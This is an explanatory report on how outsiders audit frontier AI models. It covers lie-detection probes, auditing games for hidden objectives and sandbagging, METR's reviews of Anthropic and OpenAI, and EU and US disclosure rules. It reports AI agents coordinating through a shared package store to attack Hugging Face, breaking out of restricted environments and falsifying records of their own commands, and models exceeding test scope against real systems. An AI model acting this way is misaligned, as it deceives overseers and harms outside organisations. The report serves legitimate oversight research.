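The detectors were also much less accurate on other kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues tried them, without retraining, on models that denied knowing something when a user stated a harmful purpose, gave deliberately wrong answers under similar pressure, or misdescribed themselves. With the most data and full access, the detectors' average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on to 0.67 on the new ones. On the deliberately wrong answers, they did no better than chance for two of the models.

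More access and more data sometimes made this worse. The probes may have learned to recognise traces of an instruction to lie rather than lying itself, and a probe with more access and data can learn those traces more thoroughly. An auditor might report that a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 found no lies in a model's answers, but that figure applies only to lies like those in the detector's training examples.

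#### Why the results differ from AuditBench's

In Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection task, a detector with access to one hidden layer outperformed one with 30 times as much data, but the AuditBench agent did best with black-box tools. The lie detector had a defined target and learned from hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, while the AuditBench agent had no labelled examples and first had to work out what to look for. Internal access seems most valuable when an auditor has a definite suspicion and known cases to learn from, which someone who has just received an unfamiliar model often lacks.

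The probes were also more limited than human auditors. They couldn't adapt their queries to earlier answers, and they used activations but not weights or training data. A better method might score higher with the same resources, so the scores are only a lower bound on what is achievable.

### The dispute between Casper and O'Neil

These experiments bear on Casper and colleagues' argument in early 2024 that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. At the time, outside audits of leading models relied almost entirely on queries. Google had claimed, while lobbying the European Union in 2021, that testing inputs and outputs would always be better than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues called that claim unsubstantiated.

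They objected that auditors have to guess which inputs to test, that a system can pass simple tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the answers without fixing the fault. Auditors who can only send queries also can't study a model separately from its filters, reliably explain its decisions or trace a problem to its source.

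Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms for a living, replied within weeks on the blog mathbabe, in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). O'Neil uses all the available historical records to see how a system treated real people, rather than making up questions. If a health-care algorithm treats Black patients badly, O'Neil argues, an auditor should establish that it does, and the engineers who repair it should find out why. O'Neil adds that an auditor who is also paid to fix problems has a conflict of interest. O'Neil doesn't mind what biased reasoning looks like as long as the system consistently passes a good set of tests.

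The fairness results support O'Neil. To check how a system's decisions differ between groups, an auditor needs many outputs and a good analysis more than a view of the internals. But O'Neil's method needs genuine records, and the manipulation results show how badly an auditor can do when the developer supplies false ones. It also needs a history of decisions, which a new model doesn't have before release. And the records are a form of access, because O'Neil gets them from companies that cooperate or from regulators who demand them.

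Casper and colleagues are right about faults that a model conceals or shows only in rare circumstances. In the hidden-objectives game, the team that could only send queries failed to find the hidden objective. The game also shows why it is hard to judge whether something is wrong without knowing its cause. An unwanted film recommendation and a needless decimal place look like harmless quirks, and they become alarming only when an auditor learns that both serve an aim the model is hiding.

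Black-box methods can catch serious faults that a model does not try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. A human auditor read transcripts and reports from an automated tester and correctly identified all five within two hours. The automated tester's summary alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

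Deeper access doesn't guarantee success against a model that hides its faults, either. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked auditors to spot models that deliberately performed below their ability. The auditors misjudged most of the models, even when they could study the activations and retrain the models. Casper and colleagues showed that more access lets auditors use more techniques, but the later experiments show those techniques often don't work yet. Their case for outside-the-box access has held up better, since training data helped to solve the hidden-objectives game and would have pointed auditors to the fishing trip.

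### The missing experiment: documents alone

Researchers do not seem to have published any experiment in which auditors had to judge an AI system's safety from its documentation alone. Goyal and colleagues suggest documentation as one of the resources that future studies could vary.

The closest experiment to this question, in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), looked at AI systems that carry out research and write papers about it. These systems sometimes made methodological errors, such as choosing which results to report by looking at the test data. An AI auditor that read only the finished paper judged correctly whether the work was flawed 51% of the time, about the same as chance. When it also had the logs and code, its accuracy rose to 74%. Some of the systems had invented data or used only part of a dataset without saying so in the paper, so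 even a careful reader could not have found these problems from the paper alone.

A safety version could start with AuditBench. The researchers could tell auditors about the 14 possible behaviours, add some copies of Llama without any planted behaviour, and ask for a single verdict on each model, along with a level of confidence. Different groups of auditors would receive:

- the architecture description only
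- the architecture description and an account of the training
- those documents and the developer's own test results
- the ability to query the model, with no documents
- the ability to query the model, with all the documents

The group with only the architecture description could do no better than guess, since all the models share one architecture. Its confidence would be more interesting than its accuracy, because the description would be harmful if accurate technical detail made auditors surer that a model was safe. Someone who doesn't know about the planted behaviour should write the account of training, because real developers often don't know about their models' faults either.

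To test architecture descriptions fairly, the experiment would also need faults that they can reveal. The researchers could include a looped model that reuses its storage slots, or a design with a deliberately hidden flaw. Some auditors would receive a full description and others a summary like those that companies publish. This would show how much detail an expert needs to spot such a fault, and how many experts miss it even with the full description.

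One more group should receive documents of similar length about an unrelated model. Without this comparison, researchers could mistake the effect of having something to read for the effect of knowing about the model. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave AI auditors extra background material and measured how often they could get coding agents to cheat on impossible tasks. Records of an agent's past behaviour raised the cheating score in all four pairings of auditor and agent, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. But a short summary of the test that had produced the records, without the records themselves, had most of the same effect. The auditors had probably learned what sort of trap to set, and not much about the particular agent. An open-source codebase, provided to inspire realistic tasks, lowered the score in two pairings. Neither kind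 of material had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours in the study.

### Planted faults and natural ones

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on a narrow set of examples changes a small part of its internal activity, in ways that people can interpret. A fault that develops over months of training on varied data could leave much more diffuse traces. In other ways, planted faults may be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models had no need to reason about it, and auditors could not catch them by reading their chains of thought. A model that decided on its own to underperform might write out its plan. But it might also notice the auditors and adapt to them, which a model trained to resist a fixed set of questions would not do.

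Emergent misalignment is somewhere in between. Betley and colleagues chose the insecure code, but they did not design the model's praise for Nazis or its medical advice. Auditing games could use more faults that researchers cause without specifying. Scoring the auditors would be harder, because nobody would have a complete list of the faults.

Success rates on planted faults also can't be converted directly into a probability that a real model is safe. Suppose an auditor finds a hidden fault 58% of the time when one exists, as the best AuditBench set-up did, and never raises a false alarm. If one model in ten has such a fault, a clean audit lowers the chance that a model has one from 10% to about 4.5%. If half of all models have one, a clean audit still leaves a chance of about 30%. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth for frontier models, and these experiments can't be used to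 estimate it because the researchers decide how many models are faulty.

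## Actual audits: what outside evaluators of frontier developers were shown

In auditing experiments, the researchers decide how much the auditors see, but with a real model the developer decides. Brundage and colleagues reviewed outside scrutiny of the leading companies in January 2026 and found that most assessments relied on public information and publicly available products. Outsiders rarely if ever saw training data, model internals or even basic documentation about training. Developers that gave more access usually did so under one-off contracts whose terms were rarely public, and they could influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Brundage and colleagues placed the best current practice at the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance.

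Outside evaluators gained broader access during 2026, most visibly METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities and risks of advanced AI. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. These companies also give METR access to their models for its research.

### Testing a model and reviewing a developer's argument

In an ordinary pre-release evaluation in June 2026, METR ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tried before had failed. The tasks were too easy to show where its abilities ended, so querying the model did not establish what it couldn't do. METR still concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, because the model had misread some complicated instructions and made poor choices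 in an open-ended research task. METR also relied on the trend across earlier models, and on a small amount of information from Anthropic that seemed to confirm the trend.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's arguments about its own models. The first such review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), assessed the company's case that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR read the report with and without redactions, saw internal documents, sent Anthropic written questions and interviewed its staff. It agreed with the conclusion, although it had to assume that Anthropic answered many of its questions in good faith. The questions also helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about how its training methods might make chains of thought harder to monitor. An outsider who had only Anthropic's documents would probably have shared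 the misunderstanding.

In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It read five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public and got answers to more than two dozen questions. But METR agreed with the report partly because people had used the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence anyone could have cited.

A clean record is only as reliable as the search for incidents behind it. In January, an early version of the same model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic discovered this only because, while gathering transcripts to share with METR in August, it came across a set that its own search had missed. The break-in happened in a test, so it doesn't contradict what METR had written about public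 use. But a reviewer in March would have wanted to know about it, and Anthropic didn't yet know about it either.

In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI that automates research. METR then issued an updated review, expecting Anthropic to revise the report. METR had seen non-public material, but a careful reader can also find this kind of gap between evidence and conclusion in a document.

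### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses companies and the AI they use internally, rather than one model before its release. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. They also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress.

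METR assessed whether AI agents inside the four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It used different evidence for each of the three.

To assess the models' means, METR tested them on eight open-ended challenges, which it describes in a June 2026 progress report. These ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. METR also drew on public information about how AI performs in real work, and on things that nobody had yet seen AI do. To assess motive, it collected incidents and rated how far an agent had knowingly exceeded the user's limits and how deceptive it had been.

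To assess opportunity, METR had to find out whether a company's safeguards would stop a rogue deployment. Outsiders can't learn this by querying a model, so METR depended on what the companies told it about their monitoring. It had better evidence for Anthropic, from a separate exercise inside the company to find weaknesses in the monitoring.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against efforts to stop them. METR expected the second conclusion, about what the agents could not do, to weaken substantially within months. In July, agents at OpenAI secretly organised an attack on another company. OpenAI had launched those agents, so they don't neatly fit METR's definition of a rogue deployment, but they did far more than OpenAI knew about.

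The companies had less control over publication than in earlier evaluations. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which private information METR could disclose. But no company had the right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

Any company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the release of its information. The report names four companies, but readers can't tell whether a fifth joined and then left. Companies that expect bad results have the most reason to withdraw, so a series of such reports could make the industry look safer than it is.

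METR also says that companies could anonymise or remove private information, and that it mentioned this only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions because it needs good relations with the companies. It also avoided inviting comparisons between them and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. The report is therefore better evidence about the four companies as a group than about which of them is safest.

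### A review based on one document

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three METR researchers, based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August 2026 report. They call the review "relatively lightweight". It came close to judging AI models from paperwork alone, though the researchers already knew a good deal about Anthropic's earlier models.

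Their document was also far more informative about safety than an architecture description. The public version, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others concern how much harm known faults might do, how likely unknown faults are, and whether safeguards would limit the damage.

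The third claim is that a model is very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects it across many situations. The argument depends heavily on this claim because Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model did have this fault.

Anthropic supports that claim in four ways:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
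- Experience with training processes deliberately designed to produce misalignment suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The particular training that these models went through is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- Tests of the models' alignment suggest that it is unlikely.

Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a mistake. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, the tests of the new models and the past tests of older ones are both less convincing. An architecture description would hardly help, because the four arguments concern training and behaviour. It would be more relevant to the first claim, since it could show a limit on how much a model can work out without writing anything down.

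Jurkovic and colleagues accepted the report's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of July 2026, but they did not accept much of its argument. They agreed mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their reason for agreeing will no longer hold as models become more capable, whereas good evidence about alignment might have held for longer.

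The internal version also contained examples missing from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to keep them private, since examples of weak monitoring could help someone evade it. But an expert who read only the public document would have judged the monitoring too favourably, even if every sentence in the document was true.

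Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments. However, the reviewers had not been able to check the report against the underlying records.

### More access, less published evidence

Two weeks later, METR published a much deeper look at Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on the private version of the risk report and a large amount of other non-public data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

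The companion paper, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The agreement allowed METR to say whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

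These reviews cover a different risk from the October one, so comparing them isn't a clean test of what extra access adds. They do show a drawback of greater access, because METR published all of its reasoning in October, when it saw little, but readers had to take more on trust in November, after it had seen much more. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently, but outsiders can't see that evidence to check.

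### Six days at OpenAI

The most detailed account of what outsiders saw comes from an investigation of one incident. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw. An estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave one another messages in Artifactory, a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

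METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of three people who went to OpenAI's offices. Two were from METR, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who later questioned OpenAI's statement about Astra. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

#### The terms

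OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. It invited the investigators back twice when they raised problems with the data, for a total of six days.

The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models were involved, what instructions they had, what order events happened in, how the agents reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded all other questions, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate.

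Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had limited the investigation to events between 7 and 13 July. According to METR, the agreed period began on 26 June, when an agent first gained administrator access to Artifactory. Fortune's dates roughly match the transcripts the investigators saw, nearly all of which were from 7 July or later. For the earlier days, the investigators saw one transcript and relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were not missing any critical steps.

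The investigators could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes that model as an internal research prototype that the company had not intended to release. OpenAI said it had shut the model down and encrypted it, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could query GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could request data and talk to staff, and they spoke to nine researchers in some depth.

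OpenAI could redact any non-public information other than the broad scope and terms of the investigation. It allowed the public report to quote 30 excerpts from the agents' chains of thought, compared with more than 100 in the investigators' private report, so some of the rest are paraphrased. OpenAI also removed some context about how the prototype had been trained and used. METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report.

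#### Checking whether the data were complete

On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts, followed by about 200 more. Its staff had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators tested the selection using the contents of the message board, which they had also received. They picked 100 messages at random, found 15 that concerned Hugging Face, and looked for the agents that had written them. They could trace only three to a transcript in the set. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the set covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

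On the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts that it had found with a simple text search for the message board's location. This time the investigators linked 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in the data. If agents outside the data had written 5% of the messages, a sample of 100 would include at most one of theirs only about 4% of the time. The investigators therefore had good reason to say that the data included the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that they could see a little over 90% of the activity itself.

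This is the best example of verification in these audits. The investigators had a specific claim, evidence that did not depend on how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts, and a test that the claim could fail. The first set of transcripts failed that test. OpenAI deserves credit for responding with better data, but a developer that wanted to limit the damage could have ended the visit after two days, as originally planned.

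With the additional data and time, the investigators discovered during the third visit that some agents had falsified records of their own actions. They had broken out of the restricted environments they ran in and interfered with the system that carried out their commands, so a transcript could show one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain such fakes. An earlier scan for deception had missed them.

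The fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They saw no sign of larger ones but can't rule them out, because a successful fake would be hard to detect. Auditors often use logs to check a developer's claims about its model, but in this case the model had altered some of the logs.

#### What the investigators could establish

The investigators could reconstruct the attack in detail and show that hundreds of agents had shared stolen credentials, divided up the work and run experiments to benefit the group, at the risk of failing their own tasks. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. They believed it would read their transcripts, though OpenAI had never set it up to do so.

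The chains of thought also showed that agents knew the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which one tried to. The agents' actions alone would not have revealed that any had considered alerting a human.

The findings about what agents did not do are weaker. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. The copies made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. Since the same model had taken part in the attack, the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They report that agents rarely reasoned about hiding from humans,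 but say that the scans could have missed stronger examples.

Without the prototype, the investigators also couldn't change the circumstances and run the agents again. The transcripts showed what the agents did once, but not whether they would have stopped if their tasks had been possible, or gone further if offered a more harmful shortcut. Answering those questions, which were out of scope, would have required querying the model.

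### How an architecture description would have helped

| | Frontier Risk Report | October review | Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal models with raw chains of thought; private information from four companies | Anthropic's internal risk report | About 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought; the message board; nine researchers; no queries to the main model |
| Duration | One-month assessment window | "Relatively lightweight" | Six days on site |
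| Control over publication | Companies approved the private information, not the report, and could leave silently | Anthropic could veto or redact, but did neither | OpenAI could redact private information and limited verbatim reasoning to 30 excerpts |
| Conclusion | Small rogue deployments were plausible, highly robust ones were not | Risk was low, mainly because of limited capabilities; the report could not confidently rule out misalignment | Agents knowingly joined an unauthorised attack, and some falsified records |
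| What an architecture description would have added | A limit on unwritten reasoning, to help judge the chains of thought | A little evidence about covert capabilities, none about monitoring | The same limit on unwritten reasoning; possibly a warning about the shared software store |

An architecture description could have helped the evaluators interpret the main evidence in these cases, but it could not have replaced that evidence in any of them. Two of the three audits relied on chains of thought to judge what agents were trying to do. For the OpenAI prototype, a low opaque serial depth would have been evidence against a second, unwritten plan behind the one the investigators read, though it would not have ruled out a simple unwritten motive, such as a wish to avoid being caught.

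A description of the surrounding software might have helped more, and earlier. OpenAI meant the agents to be isolated from one another, but they shared one copy of Artifactory, which doesn't keep its users' activity separate. A security expert with a full diagram of the software might have spotted this before the agents did. A summary of the system would presumably have called the agents "isolated", which would have misled readers by ruling out what went wrong.

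### What developers can still leave out

These audits took place because the developers agreed to them. Platformer points out that nothing required OpenAI to publish so much detail about the Hugging Face incident. Developers that agree to audits may differ from those that don't, so the conclusions can't be extended to developers that didn't take part. A developer may also disclose details about one incident but not another.

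METR acknowledges that, while writing about the incident, it was aware that its report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its judgement when it negotiated edits and redactions. It stands by its conclusions, but readers cannot tell how a reviewer without this concern would have worded them.

A cooperative developer can also fail to supply evidence because it doesn't know the evidence exists. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude had reached real systems during cybersecurity tests, and found three incidents. After a fourth came to light, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, which found the same four incidents and no others as serious. An auditor who had accepted the original 141,000 transcripts as the full record would have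 missed one of the four incidents.

Evaluators who run their own tests avoid part of this problem, because they keep the records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve data from a simulated network and left the model's internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. AISI didn't need Anthropic to find or select those transcripts. The rate of about 21% does not apply to Anthropic's public products, since AISI tested the model without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. The runs are still direct observations of the model's behaviour, which documentation could not have provided.

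*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a more basic objection to relying on auditors. Ajeya Cotra was one of the three investigators at OpenAI, but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Cotra thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that someone could cleanly confirm or refute. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Under those conditions, an auditor mostly adds a second expert judgement to the developer's own.

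The Hugging Face investigation supports this. Its firmest result concerned whether a set of transcripts was complete, a precise claim that sampling can test. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, it had to assess claims worded with phrases such as "somewhat unlikely". It could agree or disagree with them but had no test to settle whether they were right.

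## Legal texts: what developers must disclose, and to whom

The companies in those audits chose to give outsiders access, but the law can also force a developer to disclose information. In the European Union, this includes a description of the model's architecture, which goes to regulators and business customers. The public has no right to see it. California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced models, but these laws don't require a description of the architecture.

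### What the EU requires developers to write down

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Article 53 requires each provider to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, which include the model's architecture and its number of parameters (the numbers it learns in training). The documentation must also cover the main design choices and the reasons for them, the training method, the source of the training data, and the time and computing power used in training.

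According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, the provider has to give this documentation to the AI Office (part of the European Commission) or national authorities only if they request it. Annex XII, which the European Commission reproduces on its website, requires the provider to also give the model's architecture and number of parameters to companies that build products on it. The public gets only a summary of the training content.

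Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those that are among the most capable and could cause large-scale harm. Their documentation must also describe the developer's tests and results, any adversarial testing and, where applicable, the "system architecture", or how the software components feed into one another. A description of the system architecture could be more useful to a safety expert than the list of layers, and might have revealed the shared software store at OpenAI, for example. However, a provider might reasonably think that the rule covers its product and not its test environments.

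The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, includes a standard documentation form. The form suggests 20 words for the architecture entry and gives "a transformer architecture" as an example. Another entry allows about 100 words for the key design specifications. In 20 words, a developer could say that a model is a mixture-of-experts transformer that accepts text and images, but couldn't give enough detail for someone to calculate its opaque serial depth. A developer could also honestly describe a looped model as "a transformer" without mentioning the loops.

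Signatories whose models pose systemic risk also send the AI Office a safety report on each model. The report includes a high-level description of the model's architecture and explains how the model differs from the provider's other models. Such a comparison would have helped outsiders judge Astra, but only the AI Office would receive it.

### When the Commission can ask for more, and when it can test

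The Commission can ask for more than twenty words. Under Article 91, it can request the documentation and any further information it needs to assess the provider's compliance. For example, it could ask how many loops a model runs, or whether the model keeps a memory that people can't read.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself when the information it obtained under Article 91 is not enough to assess compliance, or when it is investigating systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts for this. It can request access to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send the model inputs and receive its outputs, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

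The article doesn't mention weights. A regulator could argue that "further appropriate technical means" covers them, and a company could argue that the phrase covers only the tools needed to run the model. Which reading is right matters because source code without weights is closer to an architecture description than to a model. An expert could use the code to count the steps in a forward pass, but not to find out what the model had learned to do.

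The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules, refusing access or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. The threat of a fine makes an architecture description more credible than a voluntary statement on social media, even if nobody checks the description, though the threat works better against deliberate lies than against honest mistakes.

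The Act also has a gap, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a prototype that OpenAI hadn't intended to release. A company in that position could argue that the Commission has no right to inspect the model.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). If a developer of such a model has annual revenue above $500 million, it must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a report with the results of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The report must state the kinds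 of output the model produces, such as text or images, but need not disclose its architecture or size.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency, within 24 hours. The largest developers also send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, which partly fills the gap in the EU's rules. They can remove trade secrets from what they publish, but must describe what kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years.

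New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows the same pattern, with a deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

| | Does the developer have to describe the architecture? | Who receives the documents? | Who has a right to test the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, along with the number of parameters | Regulators on request, and companies that build on the model | The AI Office, or experts whom the Commission appoints |
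| California's SB 53 | No | The public, with some material going only to the Office of Emergency Services | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | The public, with incident reports going to the state | Nobody |

The American laws rely on developers to test their own systems and report the results truthfully, although some newer laws and bills require independent audits. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and protects employees who report serious dangers. These provisions make it riskier to lie about safety, but they don't give outsiders a way to find out whether the developer's tests missed something.

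A public framework also contains different information from a private architecture description. An expert who reads the framework learns what the company has promised to do if its model turns out to be dangerous, but not what the model's design makes impossible. Californians get the framework, while European regulators can get both documents, at least for companies that follow the code of practice.

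### What a regulator can calculate from size

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider has to report this total when the authorities ask for the documentation, but a regulator can also estimate it from two other figures:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

To process one token, the network uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition. Tracing the errors back through the network to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight, for a total of about six. The formula leaves out some of the work of attention, which grows with the length of the text, but it is usually close.

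Suppose a company reports 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. The regulator would want to look more closely, because just over 11% more computation would take the model past the threshold, and the Act counts fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data towards the total as well as pre-training. A large reinforcement learning programme could easily add that much.

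The regulator can check the same total against the hardware. If each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 10,000 chips would need about 26 days to reach that total. A company that reported 10,000 such chips and 60 days of training would need to explain the difference. As with the count of Gemma's weights, this check shows only whether the reported figures agree, and a company could invent a consistent set.

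The formula does not fit every architecture. For a mixture-of-experts model, the calculation has to use only the active parameters, those that each token passes through, instead of the total. A looped model performs more operations than the formula gives, because every loop adds computation. The table shows how much these differences change the result.

| Model | Parameters counted | Passes through them | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
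|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 1 | 14 trillion | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| The example above | 100 billion | 1 | 15 trillion | 9.0 × 10²⁴ |
| The same example, with all layers run twice | 100 billion | 2 | 15 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3, active parameters | 37 billion | 1 | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3, all parameters (incorrect) | 671 billion | 1 | 14.8 trillion | 6.0 × 10²⁵ |

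DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from 2024, is well below the EU's threshold if the regulator counts only its active parameters and six times above it if the regulator counts them all. Annex XI requires "the architecture and number of parameters" but does not specify whether to count active or total parameters. The regulator needs the architecture in this case because the two counts put the model on opposite sides of the threshold. Even a 20-word description could be enough if it included the number of active parameters.

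### Size is becoming a poorer guide to danger

Knowing the amount of computation helps a safety regulator only if that amount indicates what the model can do. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), states in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability. Algorithmic progress means better designs, data and training methods, which let a developer get more capability from the same amount of computation.

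Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that each year developers need about six times less training computation to reach the same capability. At that rate, results that took 10²⁵ operations in 2024, when the EU adopted its threshold, would have taken about 3 × 10²³ two years later. The estimate comes from a statistical analysis of frontier models, so it may not apply to every kind of ability, but even a much slower rate would soon make a fixed threshold out of date.

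According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Those models would fall below SB 53's threshold. A reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

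McCandlish also said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. McCandlish may have inferred this, since Anthropic, as McCandlish acknowledged, can't see other developers' training figures. If the claim is right, California's main test for whether a model is dangerous enough to regulate failed in the most serious known case of the year.

Anthropic wants to keep thresholds. Since June it has recommended lowering the one for large developers to 10²⁵, and McCandlish thinks regulators should also consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research. Anthropic believes it trains its models more efficiently than most of its competitors, so the lower threshold might affect it more than them. That makes its advice a little more credible than most corporate advice on regulation.

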